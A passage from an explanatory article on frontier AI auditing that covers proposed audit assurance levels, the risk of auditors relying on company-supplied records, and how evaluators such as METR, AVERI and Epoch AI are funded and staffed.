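They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies with the most advanced models.

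The Hugging Face investigation shows why an auditor's reliance on the company matters. If an auditor had accepted OpenAI's first batches of transcripts without checking them, it could have written an honest but seriously incomplete report.

AAL-4 requires much more. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to be sure it had seen every relevant model and record, including any the company had chosen not to mention. Brundage and colleagues want research and trial audits to make the top two levels possible. They also want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, so that a developer can't keep advertising an audit of a system it has since replaced.

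The levels would make vague claims of an "independent audit" harder to defend. But a level only describes how thoroughly the auditor could look, so a developer could still pick a lenient firm to carry out an AAL-2 audit.

### Where evaluators get their money

Many of the best-known evaluators avoid the problem of fees by relying on donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In 2024 it received about $17 million through a group of donors, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024).

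This gives METR more freedom than a contractor has, but it still uses a significant amount of free computing credit from AI companies, which would be expensive to replace. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an undated forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser rule that allowed such donations from individuals other than senior decision-makers, as long as the donations made up less than half of METR's funding. She wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

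AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, and accepts money from current and former employees of frontier companies if they are not executives. Brundage argues that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, although employees often own shares in their company. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's other funders. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers and the AI Underwriting Company would benefit from a market in AI insurance, so both have a stake in the policies that AVERI studies. AVERI is open about its funders, which at least lets readers take these interests into account.

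Evaluators can also become too dependent on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports AVERI. If a donor of that size lost interest or changed its views, several organisations could have funding trouble at the same time. Even a donor that doesn't sell AI models may have investments in AI companies, so an evaluator that refuses money from developers still needs to say where its donors' money comes from.

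Skilled people are scarcer than money in AI evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and Barnes says that METR struggles to compete for staff with AI companies, where pay is rising rapidly. The shortage gives established evaluators some bargaining power, because an evaluator with more requests than it can handle loses less if one developer drops it.

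The shortage of qualified evaluators also makes the Gujarat reform harder to copy. The experiment used 42 certified audit firms in its first year, and more firms volunteered than it could use. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model properly, and one of them has a conflict of interest, the developer can predict fairly well who will be chosen, even in a random draw. Training more evaluators would help, but many of the best-qualified people currently earn more by building the models.
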